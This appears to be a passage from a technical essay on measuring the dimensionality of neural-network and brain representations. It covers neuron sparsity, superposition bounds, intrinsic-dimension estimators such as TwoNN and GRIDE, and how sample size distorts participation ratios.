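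*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), a companion study to Cammarata's essay, tested whether only strong activations matter. It used a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. When the researchers kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer's chosen experts and set the rest to zero, the model's prediction error, or loss, rose by only 2.9%. AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons, which could be used to tell passages that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had one role or one dominant role, but some had mixed roles.

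The most direct challenge comes from *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which measured how many neurons remain after this pruning in 23 open models, using the same 2.9% limit. Within each family of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number needed rose.

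| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

These counts cover a whole prediction, which involves many concepts, so we can infer little from them about any single concept. They show how large a complete neuron-level explanation would be. inneratom-ai also noticed that Tigges and colleagues had left one always-active expert untouched. When that expert's neurons are included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons instead of 7.8%.

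A circuit for one task can be far smaller. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behavior on a standard test of subject-verb agreement. They also found that circuits built from neurons were as sparse as those built from SAE features. Earlier comparisons favored SAEs, but they measured MLP outputs in the coordinates of the residual stream, where the axes no longer correspond to neurons.

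A network can have clean MLP neurons and still use superposition elsewhere. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, because it is more needed in the stream and using it everywhere would cause too much interference. On this view, evidence about neurons doesn't determine how many concepts the stream can hold.

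### How many features fit in *d* dimensions

In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) prove limits on the number of features a model can store. They distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility, which researchers often treat as the same idea. Linear representation means that an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the feature's value. Linear accessibility means that a weighted sum of the activation's coordinates can recover each value. A model can represent features linearly without making them linearly accessible.

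Garg and colleagues ask how many neurons, their term for coordinates, are needed to represent *m* features when at most *k* are active at once and their values lie between −1 and 1. Every readout must be correct to within a fixed error ε, whichever *k* features are active. If the readout can be any algorithm, classical results show that a number of neurons proportional to *k* log(*m*/*k*) is enough. If it must be a weighted sum, Garg and colleagues prove that a number proportional to *k*² log *m* is enough, and that at least a constant multiple of (*k*²/log *k*) log(*m*/*k*) is necessary.

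The upper bound follows from choosing directions at random. If every pair of directions overlaps by less than ε/*k*, then *k* active features can distort a readout by at most *k* × ε/*k* = ε. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√*d*, so an overlap of ε/*k* takes about *k*²/ε² dimensions. The factor log *m* is needed to keep every pair below that limit, including those that overlap most.

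The lower bound is harder to prove because the probe that reads a feature need not point in the feature's own direction. Garg and colleagues use a table of how strongly each probe responds to each feature. The table has rank at most *d*, and its diagonal entries must be close to 1. An earlier theorem by Alon shows that such a table must have a large off-diagonal entry when *d* is small. Applying the theorem to every large subset of features gives enough interfering pairs that some probe has *k* interfering features all pushing its readout the same way. Adding a bias and a nonlinear function after the weighted sum does little to lower the bound, so the limit also applies to an ordinary neuron reading the stream.

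The number of dimensions needed grows much faster with the number of features active together than with the total number of features. Under the upper bound, going from 10,000 features to 100 million only doubles the dimensions required, while doubling the number of active features quadruples them.

The required number of dimensions grows quadratically because the method must work for every combination of active features. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026) considers random directions and one fixed set of active features. The overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel, so their sum grows with √*k* instead of *k*, and a number of dimensions proportional to *k* log *m* is enough with high probability. For 100,000 features, ten of them active, an error of 0.5 and no other noise, Vompa's formula gives about 1,350 dimensions for a 99%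 chance of success. The construction that works for every set of ten needs about 22,000. A model with 4,096 dimensions could therefore read nearly all combinations correctly and still fail on some unusual ones.

These bounds don't determine how many neurons a feature uses. Rotating all the directions and probes together leaves every readout unchanged, so the results concern dimensions, regardless of the choice of axes. They imply only that features can't each have their own neuron when there are more features than neurons.

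A feature's direction and its probe can also use different numbers of neurons. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with features for "cat" and "happy". Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (0.6, 0.8). The probe (1, −0.75) reads "cat" perfectly, giving 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". The direction for "cat" has a participation ratio of 1, while its probe has a ratio of about 1.9. For "happy", the probe (0, 1.25) uses one neuron and the direction uses two. Researchers should therefore specify whether a neuron count refers to the direction, which writes the concept, or the probe, which reads it.

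### What a clean neuron implies about a concept

The 90% estimate is about how many concepts each neuron represents, and doesn't measure how many neurons share a given concept. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. The neurons can be interpreted individually, but no small group of them contains the fact. If 300 neurons contributed equally to a concept, removing one would weaken it by a third of a percent.

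Clean neurons don't determine the number of directions either. Suppose *n* neurons contribute to a concept, and neuron *i* has activation *h*ᵢ and output vector *w*ᵢ. Together they add *h*₁*w*₁ + … + *h*ₙ*w*ₙ to the residual stream. If all the activations are proportional to the concept's strength *s*, so that *h*ᵢ = *c*ᵢ*s*, the sum is *s*(*c*₁*w*₁ + … + *c*ₙ*w*ₙ), which lies along a single direction however large *n* is. If the activations vary independently, the sum can move in as many as *n* directions. For French text, one neuron might respond to common function words, another to place names and a third to accented letters. Each neuron would be clean, but the dimensionality of "French" would depend on how often these three features appear together.

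A clean neuron can still be useful when it captures only part of a concept. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons for safety-related concepts and found that the neurons' output vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. One plausible reason for the difference is that steering a model toward a concept requires only one effective way to do so, while detecting every instance requires all the neurons that respond to some form of the concept.

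Premise 3 is most open to challenge when many neurons write to one direction. Such a concept would score as simple on any measure of directions, and a single vector might steer it, but an auditor looking for its mechanism would have to examine hundreds of neurons.

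## Intrinsic dimension and curved representations

Spectral measures count only straight directions, so some researchers instead estimate intrinsic dimension, which is the number of coordinates needed to describe a set of activations locally, even if the set is curved. Linear dimension is the number of straight directions needed to contain the set.

When a layer represents the hour of the day as an angle on a circle, the representation has an intrinsic dimension of 1, because the angle alone specifies a position. Its linear dimension is 2, because the circle fits in a plane but not on a line.

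The gap can be much larger. Suppose a layer represents an angle *t* with 100 coordinates: cos *t*, sin *t*, cos 2*t*, sin 2*t*, up to cos 50*t*, sin 50*t*. The activations still form one closed curve, so their intrinsic dimension is 1, but the curve spans all 100 dimensions. If every angle is equally likely, the coordinates have equal variances and no correlations, so the stable rank, participation ratio and effective rank are all 100.

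### The TwoNN estimator

TwoNN, the most common way to estimate intrinsic dimension, uses only the two nearest neighbors of each point. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) derives it from the fact that the volume of a ball in *d* dimensions grows as its radius to the power *d*. For each activation, the method computes the ratio μ = *r*₂/*r*₁, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the distances to the nearest and second-nearest neighbors.

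If the points are spread evenly in the neighborhood, the nearest neighbor is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius *r*₂. A smaller ball of radius *r*₂/*x* has a fraction *x*⁻ᵈ of that volume, so the probability that μ exceeds *x* is *x*⁻ᵈ. This probability doesn't depend on the density of the data, because packing the points more tightly shrinks both distances by the same factor. The median ratio is 2^(1/*d*), which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions.

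Under this distribution, the natural logarithm of μ averages 1/*d*. Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, derive an unbiased estimate for *n* points:

*d* ≈ (*n* − 1) / Σ log μᵢ

Here is the calculation for five points.

| Point | *r*₁ | *r*₂ | μ | log μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.55 | 1.1 | 0.095 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.2 | 0.182 |
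| C | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 0.336 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.51 | 1.7 | 0.531 |
| E | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2.5 | 0.916 |

The logarithms add up to 2.06, so the estimate is 4/2.06, or about 1.94. The standard error is roughly *d*/√*n*, so five points are far too few in practice. With 10,000 points, the error is about 1% of the estimate.

Facco and colleagues originally fitted a line to the distribution of the ratios instead of using this formula. On 2,500 points from a Swiss roll (a flat sheet rolled up in three dimensions), they estimated a dimension of 2.01. But a few extreme ratios can ruin the fit. For a heavy-tailed set of points in 20 dimensions, the estimate was 6.05 with all the points and 22.16 without the 10% with the highest ratios.

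High dimensions cause a different problem because the number of points needed to fill a space evenly grows exponentially with its dimension. A real data set soon becomes too sparse for the density to be constant out to each point's second-nearest neighbor. Denti and colleagues advise treating estimates in high dimensions as lower bounds.

Intrinsic dimension can't exceed linear dimension, but it can exceed the participation ratio. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, gives an example with 1,000 points in a plane. The TwoNN estimate of their intrinsic dimension is 1.94, while the participation ratio is 1.51 when computed from unsquared singular values and would be about 1.15 with the usual squared values. Most of the variance lies along one direction, but each point's nearest neighbors are spread across both dimensions of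 the plane.

### Noise and the GRIDE estimator

Nearest neighbors are close together, so a little noise can dominate the distances between them. Denti and colleagues generated 5,000 points on a spiral in three dimensions, then added noise to all three coordinates. A single random number determined each point's position before the noise was added, so the intrinsic dimension should have been 1, but the TwoNN estimator gave 2.99. Collecting more data makes this worse, because neighbors get closer while the noise stays the same size.

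Denti and colleagues' solution is GRIDE, the generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator. It replaces the first and second neighbors with more distant ones, usually the *k*-th and the 2*k*-th. The ball that reaches the 2*k*-th neighbor holds twice as many points as the ball that reaches the *k*-th, so it has about twice the volume. For large *k*, the ratio of the radii is therefore close to 2^(1/*d*), and *d* is close to log 2 / log μ. (For small *k*, GRIDE finds the *d* that makes the observed ratios most likely.)

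Researchers repeat the estimate for increasing *k* and look for a plateau, a range of scales over which it hardly changes. Denti and colleagues tested this on 50,000 points spread over a plane, with noise of standard deviation 0.01 perpendicular to it. The estimate was 2.85 when the neighbors were about 0.01 away, fell to 2.1 at a distance of 0.08, and then leveled off around 2. Facco and colleagues had varied the scale by discarding points at random, which also moves neighbors apart. GRIDE keeps all the data, so it remains accurate at scales where their method leaves only a dozen points.

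The neighborhood can also be too large. Suppose *k* is so large that the 2*k*-th neighbor of a point on a circle is the point directly opposite. The *k*-th neighbor is then a quarter of the way around. These neighbors are 2 and √2 times the radius away, so the ratio of their distances is √2 and the estimate is log 2 / log √2 = 2. At that scale GRIDE returns the circle's linear dimension. An estimate is therefore hard to interpret unless we know the scale at which it was made.

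### The other "intrinsic dimension"

In deep learning, the same term also refers to the number of parameters that must be free for training to succeed. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, measure it by restricting training to a random subspace. A network with *D* parameters starts at a random point θ₀. Its parameters can then take only the values

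θ = θ₀ + *Pz*

where *P* is a fixed random matrix with *D* rows and *d* columns, and *z* is a list of *d* numbers. Training adjusts only *z*. The researchers increase *d* until the restricted network performs nearly as well as one trained in full, usually 90% as well, and call that value of *d* the intrinsic dimension.

If a solution only has to satisfy ten independent linear equations, ten is generally the fewest free numbers that can satisfy them, however many parameters the network has. In Li and colleagues' toy problem, training began to succeed at exactly *d* = 10. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (2026) applied the same method to two ways of training networks to solve differential equations. With ten free dimensions, both reached the same loss as full training, though more slowly.

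Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) report in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* that Aghajanyan and colleagues extended this work to language models and found that a low intrinsic dimension in parameter space makes fine-tuning easier. Such results motivated LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small low-rank change to each weight matrix.

The two quantities are easy to confuse because both are usually tiny compared with the size of the network, and researchers cite both as evidence that networks are simpler than they look. They may also be correlated, since Cheng and colleagues found in earlier work that the intrinsic dimension of a data set's *activations* is related to how easily a model can be fine-tuned on that data set. But a point in parameter space is an entire network, while a point in activation space is the network's response to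 one input. One free parameter that rescales a weight matrix can change the activations for every input, in hundreds of directions, so a behavior that takes ten free parameters to learn need not occupy ten directions in activation space. Only the activation-space quantity is relevant to premise 1.

### How intrinsic dimension changes across layers

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues reported that the intrinsic dimension of a trained network's activations rises and then falls across its layers. Cheng and colleagues looked for this pattern in five language models with 6.5 to 8 billion parameters, each with 32 layers and 4,096-dimensional activations. They took sets of 10,000 sequences, each 20 words long, from books, Wikipedia and a mixed collection of text, and recorded the activation at the last token of each sequence. They applied GRIDE at every layer, choosing *k* from the plateau, typically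 about 32.

The estimates were in the tens at most layers, far below 4,096. In four of the models, the estimates had a peak that began around layer 6 or 7 and was mostly over by layer 20. In the fifth, OPT, it ran from about layer 17 to layer 23. When the researchers shuffled the words, the intrinsic dimension stayed low throughout, so the peak depends on the text's structure and not only on its vocabulary.

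Cheng and colleagues used several kinds of evidence to work out what happens in these layers:

- **Probes.** They trained small nonlinear probes at every layer. Accuracy on surface properties, such as the length of the sentence, fell as the peak began. Accuracy on grammar and meaning (for example, detecting two swapped words or a noun replaced at random) reached its maximum, or close to it, within the peak.
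- **Transfer.** Linear classifiers for the sentiment of film reviews and the toxicity of comments also reached their full accuracy within the peak.
- **Similarity between models.** For each sequence, they found its nearest neighbor in one model's activations and checked how highly that neighbor ranked in another model's. The rankings agreed well where the two models' peaks overlapped.
- **Prediction quality.** Models with an earlier peak predicted the next token better. The rank correlation between the layer where the peak began and the average prediction error was 0.65 (*p* = 0.01). Higher peaks also went with lower error, but the correlation of −0.46 was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

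The last result is the weakest. It rests on 15 combinations of model and text collection, from only five models. The three points from OPT could account for much of the result because OPT's peak is so late. The evidence from probes is stronger but still correlational. Cheng and colleagues suggest testing for a causal link by removing layers or limiting their dimensionality.

Researchers also disagree about which phase matters. Valeriani and colleagues had earlier found that information about meaning emerges in the low-dimensional valley *after* the first peak. Cheng and colleagues attribute part of the difference to method, since the earlier study averaged activations over all the tokens in a sequence and read out meaning with a nearest-neighbor classifier.

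These results count against using low dimensionality as a sign of legibility. Intrinsic dimension is low before the peak, where probes for grammar and meaning do poorly, and usually low again after it, where the same probes do well. A low estimate therefore doesn't distinguish a layer that has not yet computed a property from one where the property is easy to read.

### When local and global measures disagree

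Linear measures of dimension can change differently across layers. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small 12-layer transformers and found that the participation ratio of the residual stream dropped to about 10 in the middle layers and rose to 70 or more in the last. Cheng and colleagues found roughly the reverse profile, but the models differ in size and training, so the contrast might not come from the measures.

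Gupta and Shenk avoid this problem in their study of time horizons by applying several measures to the same seven models. They report that TwoNN estimates fall with depth in five of the models while effective rank rises. The table shows the TwoNN estimates for prompts with an explicit short horizon, averaged over each third of the network.

| Model | First third | Middle third | Last third | Correlation with depth |
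|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.5 | 13.5 | 12.5 | −0.83 |
| Qwen3-4B | 10.7 | 13.1 | 11.9 | +0.10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.6 | 12.9 | 11.6 | +0.13 |
| Qwen3-14B | 11.7 | 11.8 | 11.2 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.1 | 10.5 | 10.4 | −0.35 |
| Gemma2-2B | 13.5 | 9.5 | 10.4 | −0.53 |
| Pythia-12B | 15.1 | 9.9 | 9.9 | −0.73 |

The decline is clear in at most four models, since Qwen3-14B is nearly flat. The two exceptions, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, are highest in the middle third, which is closer to what Cheng and colleagues found.

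Intrinsic dimension can fall while effective rank rises. In the 100-coordinate example, adding more frequencies would make the curve wind through more directions without giving it a second degree of freedom. Gupta and Shenk describe the later layers similarly, with points packed into lower-dimensional neighborhoods while the overall spectrum spreads out. But different things also distort the two measures. TwoNN uses the smallest possible scale, where noise matters most, and Gupta and Shenk computed effective rank from unsquared singular values, which gives more weight to the tail of the spectrum.

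The participation ratio followed a third pattern. In most of the models, it started high, fell to nearly 1 in the middle layers and recovered slightly at the end. An auditor could therefore describe the same middle layers as having about one dimension or more than ten, depending on the measure. A handful of extreme activations may explain this, since they can account for most of the variance while hardly affecting the distances between ordinary neighbors.

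Estimates of intrinsic dimension depend on the choice of inputs as much as spectra do. Gupta and Shenk also used prompts with no stated horizon, such as the fragment "The individual is". In the Qwen models, the activations for these fragments had an intrinsic dimension of about 2, compared with 12 to 14 when the sentence named an activity that implied a horizon. They conclude that the horizon accounts for the additional dimensions. A simpler explanation is that the fragments varied little, since the 7,064 fragments included only 711 distinct ones, averaging about three words. Completing them in any varied way might have raised the estimate as much.

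### Straight tools and curved concepts

Linear probes, steering vectors and SAE features all use straight directions. Premise 1 requires a count of those directions, which intrinsic dimension does not provide. A straight line, the circle of hours and the curve through 100 dimensions all have an intrinsic dimension of 1, but describing them linearly takes 1, 2 and 100 directions respectively.

Linear dimension, by contrast, can make a concept look harder to work with than it is. A corkscrew with coordinates (cos *t*, sin *t*, *t*) has intrinsic dimension 1 and linear dimension 3, but the third coordinate alone gives the exact position along it. A probe needs only one direction along which the concept steadily increases. The corkscrew has such a direction, unlike the circle, but neither intrinsic nor linear dimension is enough to determine whether a curve has one.

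Curvature could still cause trouble for steering. Moving in a straight line from midnight to noon on the circle of hours passes through the center, which represents no hour at all, whereas moving along the curve passes through six in the morning. Gupta and Shenk tested whether this matters for time horizons. At each layer, they fitted a smooth curve through the average activations for their ten horizons. The curve was typically three to six times as long as the straight line between its ends, even though their main text describes it as nearly straight in later layers. (A semicircle is only 1.57 times as long.)

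They then steered along both paths and scored how natural the resulting states were. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and prompt type, the two paths' scores never differed by more than 0.0005. The largest exception was Gemma2-2B with implied horizons, where the curved path scored better by up to 0.248. The straight path may have done so well because the horizon averages advance steadily along the probe's direction, as on a corkscrew. The test was lenient, though, because the score came from a final-layer probe that separates only short horizons from long ones, so it could have missed damage to anything else the model represents.

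A low intrinsic dimension is most useful when the linear dimension is higher, because the gap suggests that a researcher should fit a curve instead of collecting more directions. The circular features that some models use for weekdays are an example. Intrinsic dimension is difficult to estimate for a single concept, however, because TwoNN and GRIDE need many points that differ only in that concept. The 10 to 15 dimensions in the table above reflect everything that varied among the prompts. The ten horizon averages do isolate the concept, but they are far too few for either estimator.

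## Dimensionality in brain recordings and the errors of measuring it

A brain circuit in a mammal can contain a million to a billion neurons, but a typical experiment records hundreds. One reason neuroscientists measure dimensionality is that if the whole circuit's activity follows only a few directions, a small sample of neurons may be enough to reveal them. *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement* (Gao, Trautmann et al., 2017) reviewed 20 experiments on monkeys, rodents and insects. Between 1 and 12 directions captured much of the variance in recordings of 20 to 993 neurons.

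Such low numbers could mean that the circuit is simple, but they could also result from a simple experiment or too little data. The same doubt applies to language models, so the neuroscientists' results are mainly relevant to premise 1.

### How the task limits dimensionality

Gao and colleagues proved that the experiment itself sets a ceiling on the participation ratio. Suppose a monkey takes a time *T* to reach for a target, and its neurons need a time τ to change their pattern of activity appreciably. The activity can then turn in a new direction only about *T*/τ times during the reach. The exact ceiling is √(2/π) × *T*/τ, or about 0.8 × *T*/τ. If the monkey reaches at every angle, the activity also varies with the angle, and it changes appreciably only over some angular distance Δ. The two ceilings multiply:

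neural task complexity = (2/π) × (*T*/τ) × (2π/Δ) = 4*T*/(τΔ)

The participation ratio can't exceed the neural task complexity or the number of recorded neurons. If the experiment uses *P* separate stimuli instead of a continuous range, the neural task complexity is *P*.

The theory was tested on recordings from the motor and premotor cortex of two monkeys as they reached in eight directions. Each reach took about 600 milliseconds.

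| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons | 109 | 42 |
| τ | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Δ | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| Neural task complexity | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Participation ratio | 7.1 | 4.6 |

Both participation ratios are far below the number of neurons and much closer to the ceiling. When Gao and colleagues looked at a single angle or moment, discarding up to two-thirds of the neurons made little difference. They concluded that the activity was about as high-dimensional as the task and the smoothness of the activity allowed. The evidence is weaker for monkey G, whose ratio is only 53% of its ceiling.

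They also predicted that recording all 500 million or so neurons in the motor cortex would not raise the ratio above 10.5 and 8.6 for this task. This assumes that the unrecorded neurons resemble the recorded ones. *Motor cortex flexibly deploys a high-dimensional repertoire of subskills* (2025) argues that about 100 neurons are too few to resolve such activity. In that study, two monkeys pushed forward on a fixed handle with varying force while the researchers recorded about 1,000 neurons. Motor cortex activity was high-dimensional, but activity in the spinal neurons that drive the muscles was simple and low-dimensional. The task was different, so the result doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that a behavior with a one-dimensional output can depend on high-dimensional activity upstream.

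In other cases, the dimensionality of activity is well below the ceiling. *Regional specialization of movement encoding across the primate sensorimotor cortex* (2025) estimates a ceiling of 7.4 by dividing the length of a walking cycle (942 milliseconds) by the width of the filter used to smooth the recordings (128 milliseconds). The measured dimensionalities were between 2 and 4. Halving the filter width hardly changed them, so neither the task's length nor the smoothing explains the low values.

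The number of distinct prompts in an interpretability study sets a similar limit on the dimensionality it can measure, though researchers rarely calculate it. With 20 distinct sentences, the activations at the last word span at most 19 dimensions after centering.

### High dimensionality and flexible readouts

The dimensionality of a code also limits what later neurons can compute from it. Consider four berries that differ in color and shape, an example adapted from Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*. Neuron 1 responds only to color and neuron 2 only to shape. Neuron 3 responds to a combination of the two, and its value is the product of the others. (All values are relative to each neuron's average.)

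| Berry | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 1 + neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, round | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Blue, round | −1 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Red, long | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Blue, long | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The participation ratio is 2 for the first two neurons and 3 for all three. There are 16 ways to sort the four berries into two labeled groups. A linear classifier, which compares a weighted sum with a threshold, can make 14 of them using neurons 1 and 2. It can't separate the red round and blue long berries from the other two, with either labeling. With neuron 3 added, it can make all 16.

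Neuroscientists say a neuron like neuron 3 has nonlinear mixed selectivity. In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues studied such neurons in recordings from the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. The monkeys had to remember two objects and their order, and then either recognize the sequence or recall it. Two kinds of test, four possible first objects and three remaining second objects gave 24 conditions. Rigotti and colleagues estimated how many of the 2²⁴ ways to split these conditions into two groups a linear classifier could achieve, and took the base-2 logarithm of that number as the dimensionality.

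The data came from 237 recorded neurons and additional simulated neurons with the same statistics. With enough neurons, the dimensionality reached its maximum of 24. In simulated populations where each neuron responded to only one aspect of the task, it stayed below 8. Unlike the participation ratio, this measure fully counts a low-variance direction if a classifier can read it reliably.

Dimensionality also fell when the monkeys made mistakes in the recall task. Rigotti and colleagues ruled out differences in the number of trials, the average firing rate and the variability of single neurons as explanations. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* (2023) reports a similar result in mice that had to combine two cues to choose a direction. In the retrosplenial cortex, each neuron carried 86% less information about the combination on error trials. The mice's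 timing was similar on correct and error trials, so they had probably not just stopped paying attention.

These results give some support to premise 2 because they link the extra dimensions to behavior. But they are correlations, and they concern the animal's success. They don't show whether a researcher would find the mechanism easier or harder to locate.

### Low dimensionality and generalization

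The third neuron can make a classifier generalize worse. Suppose the classifier learns to tell red from blue using only the round berries. Neurons 1 and 3 predict color equally well for these berries, so the classifier might add them. The sum, shown in the last column of the table, separates the round berries perfectly but is 0 for both long ones, so it can't tell their colors apart. Without neuron 3, the classifier would have to rely on neuron 1, which works for all four berries.

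Johnston and Fusi showed this effect on a larger scale. They trained a network to turn five independent variables into a high-dimensional code, in which about 4% of the units were active for any one input. The participation ratio rose from 5 to about 190. Linear classifiers trained on one half of the range of inputs were accurate on that half but much less accurate on the other.

They then fed this code to a second network and trained it on several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task divided the space of the five variables with a random boundary. With at least eight tasks, a new classifier trained on half of the range was more than 90% accurate on the other half. Johnston and Fusi call a representation abstract if it allows such transfer. The abstract representation emerges because all the tasks depend on the same five variables, so training strengthens a component with about five dimensions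 that is useful for every task.

Low dimensionality alone was not enough, because a network trained on a single task collapsed its representation onto one dimension and discarded most of the information needed for other tasks. Networks that learned 15 tasks based on the five variables and more than 45 tasks with arbitrary groupings kept a strong abstract structure and added a smaller nonlinear component for the arbitrary tasks. Johnston and Fusi believe that such a compromise between abstract and nonlinear structure is fundamental to how brains represent information.

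A linear probe is also a simple readout, so the same tradeoff complicates premise 4. In a high-dimensional representation, a probe can learn almost any labeling of its training prompts, but it may fail on new kinds of prompts. Fewer probes succeed in a low-dimensional representation, but the successful ones are more likely to transfer if the remaining dimensions match the concept. High dimensionality could therefore predict success on familiar kinds of prompts and failure on new ones.

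In *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, Stringer, Pachitariu and colleagues (2019) describe a related tradeoff between efficiency and robustness. A population carries the most information when its responses are high-dimensional and uncorrelated, but lower-dimensional, correlated responses are more robust. Their data, published as *Recordings of 10,000 neurons in visual cortex* (2018), include the responses of about 10,000 mouse neurons to 2,800 natural images. The variance along the *n*-th principal direction fell roughly as 1/*n*, even after they altered the images to remove the power law in the images' own spectrum.

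They also proved that if the variance fell any more slowly, the code would not be smooth, and nearly identical images could produce very different responses. On this account, the visual cortex uses about as many dimensions as it can without losing smoothness. But the exact slope is hard to measure, especially when there are more neurons than trials. In *Revisiting the high-dimensional geometry of population responses in the visual cortex*, Pospisil and Pillow developed estimators for this problem and found that the variance along later directions falls faster than 1/*n*.

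"High-dimensional" also means something different here than it does for the participation ratio. If 2,800 eigenvalues followed 1/*n* exactly, the participation ratio would be only about 44.

### The number of recorded neurons

We can calculate how the participation ratio depends on the number of neurons without finding any eigenvalues. The eigenvalues add up to the total variance, and their squares add up to the sum of the squares of all the entries in the covariance matrix. For *N* neurons with variances σᵢ² and covariances *C*ᵢⱼ, the participation ratio is therefore

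PR = (Σσᵢ²)² / (Σσᵢ⁴ + Σ*C*ᵢⱼ²)

where the last sum covers all pairs of different neurons, counted in both orders. Let *a* be the average variance, *b* the average squared variance and *c* the average squared covariance. Then

PR = *Na*² / (*b* + (*N* − 1)*c*)

As *N* grows, the term with *c* dominates the denominator, and the ratio approaches *a*²/*c*. If the neurons are uncorrelated, *c* is 0 and the ratio grows without limit.

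Suppose every neuron has a variance of 1 and the root-mean-square covariance is 0.1. Then *c* is 0.01, and the ratio is *N* / (1 + 0.01(*N* − 1)). That is about 34 for 50 neurons and 91 for 1,000, and it approaches 100 as *N* grows. A correlation of 0.1 is weak, since one neuron then predicts only 1% of another's variance, but there are so many pairs that correlations of this size still cap the dimensionality.

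Wang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *The geometry and dimensionality of brain-wide activity*, saw this pattern in larval zebrafish. They imaged about 2,000 small regions per fish, each probably containing several neurons, and computed the participation ratio for random subsets of these regions. The ratio grew with subset size, then leveled off at the value predicted from the variances and covariances.

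With a good estimate of the covariances, researchers can extrapolate from a small recording. Dahmen, Recanatesi and colleagues did this for the visual cortex of mice in *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity* (2026). From recordings of 125 to 520 neurons per session, they estimated that the participation ratio levels off by a few thousand neurons. To check the method, they took random sets of 275 neurons from larger recordings of the frontal cortex, extrapolated to 10,000 neurons and compared the results with direct measurements. The true value was on average within one standard deviation of the extrapolated one, but the standard deviation was typically 28% of the true value, so the estimate is rough.

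Dahmen and colleagues also simulated two networks, one with strong connections between its neurons and one with weak connections. In small samples of neurons, dimensionality grew with sample size in much the same way in both networks, because at that scale it depends mostly on how unequal the neurons' variances are, which was the same in both. The difference in their covariances became important only in larger samples.

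Researchers can record every unit of an artificial network, so they don't need to extrapolate within one model. The formula still matters if they measure only some of the units or compare layers of different widths.

### The number of inputs

Researchers can't run a model on every possible text, so the number of inputs remains a source of error. The reason becomes clear if we compute the participation ratio from pairs of inputs. Let *x*ᵢ be the centered activation for input *i*. For *M* inputs,

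1/PR = Σ(*x*ᵢ · *x*ⱼ)² / (Σ|*x*ᵢ|²)²

The sum in the numerator covers all *M*² pairs, including each input paired with itself. Suppose all the activations have the same length. Each self-pair then contributes 1/*M*², and there are *M* of them, so together they add 1/*M* even if different inputs have nothing in common. The other pairs contribute about 1/true, where "true" is the participation ratio for unlimited inputs. The result is

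1/measured ≈ 1/true + 1/*M*

Gaussian data in many dimensions follow this rule closely because the data vectors have nearly equal lengths. With 200 inputs, a true dimensionality of 100 is measured as about 67.

| True value | 50 inputs | 200 inputs | 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.3 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 33 | 67 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 48 | 167 | 500 |

The error is larger for high-dimensional data, so small samples make differences in dimensionality look smaller. With 50 inputs, true values of 10 and 1,000 give estimates that differ less than sixfold. To come within 10% of the true value, a researcher needs about nine times as many inputs as there are dimensions.

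Unequal sample sizes can reverse a ranking. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 prompts for a behavior with a true dimensionality of 50, but only 80 prompts for another with a true dimensionality of 100. The measured values would be about 48 and 44, so the second behavior would wrongly appear simpler.

Chun and colleagues, in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, derive a more general rule for experiments that also sample *N* neurons at random:

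1/measured ≈ 1/true + 1/*M* + 1/*N*

For the earlier example of 50 neurons, with unlimited inputs and a limit of 100, this rule gives 33, close to the exact value of 34.

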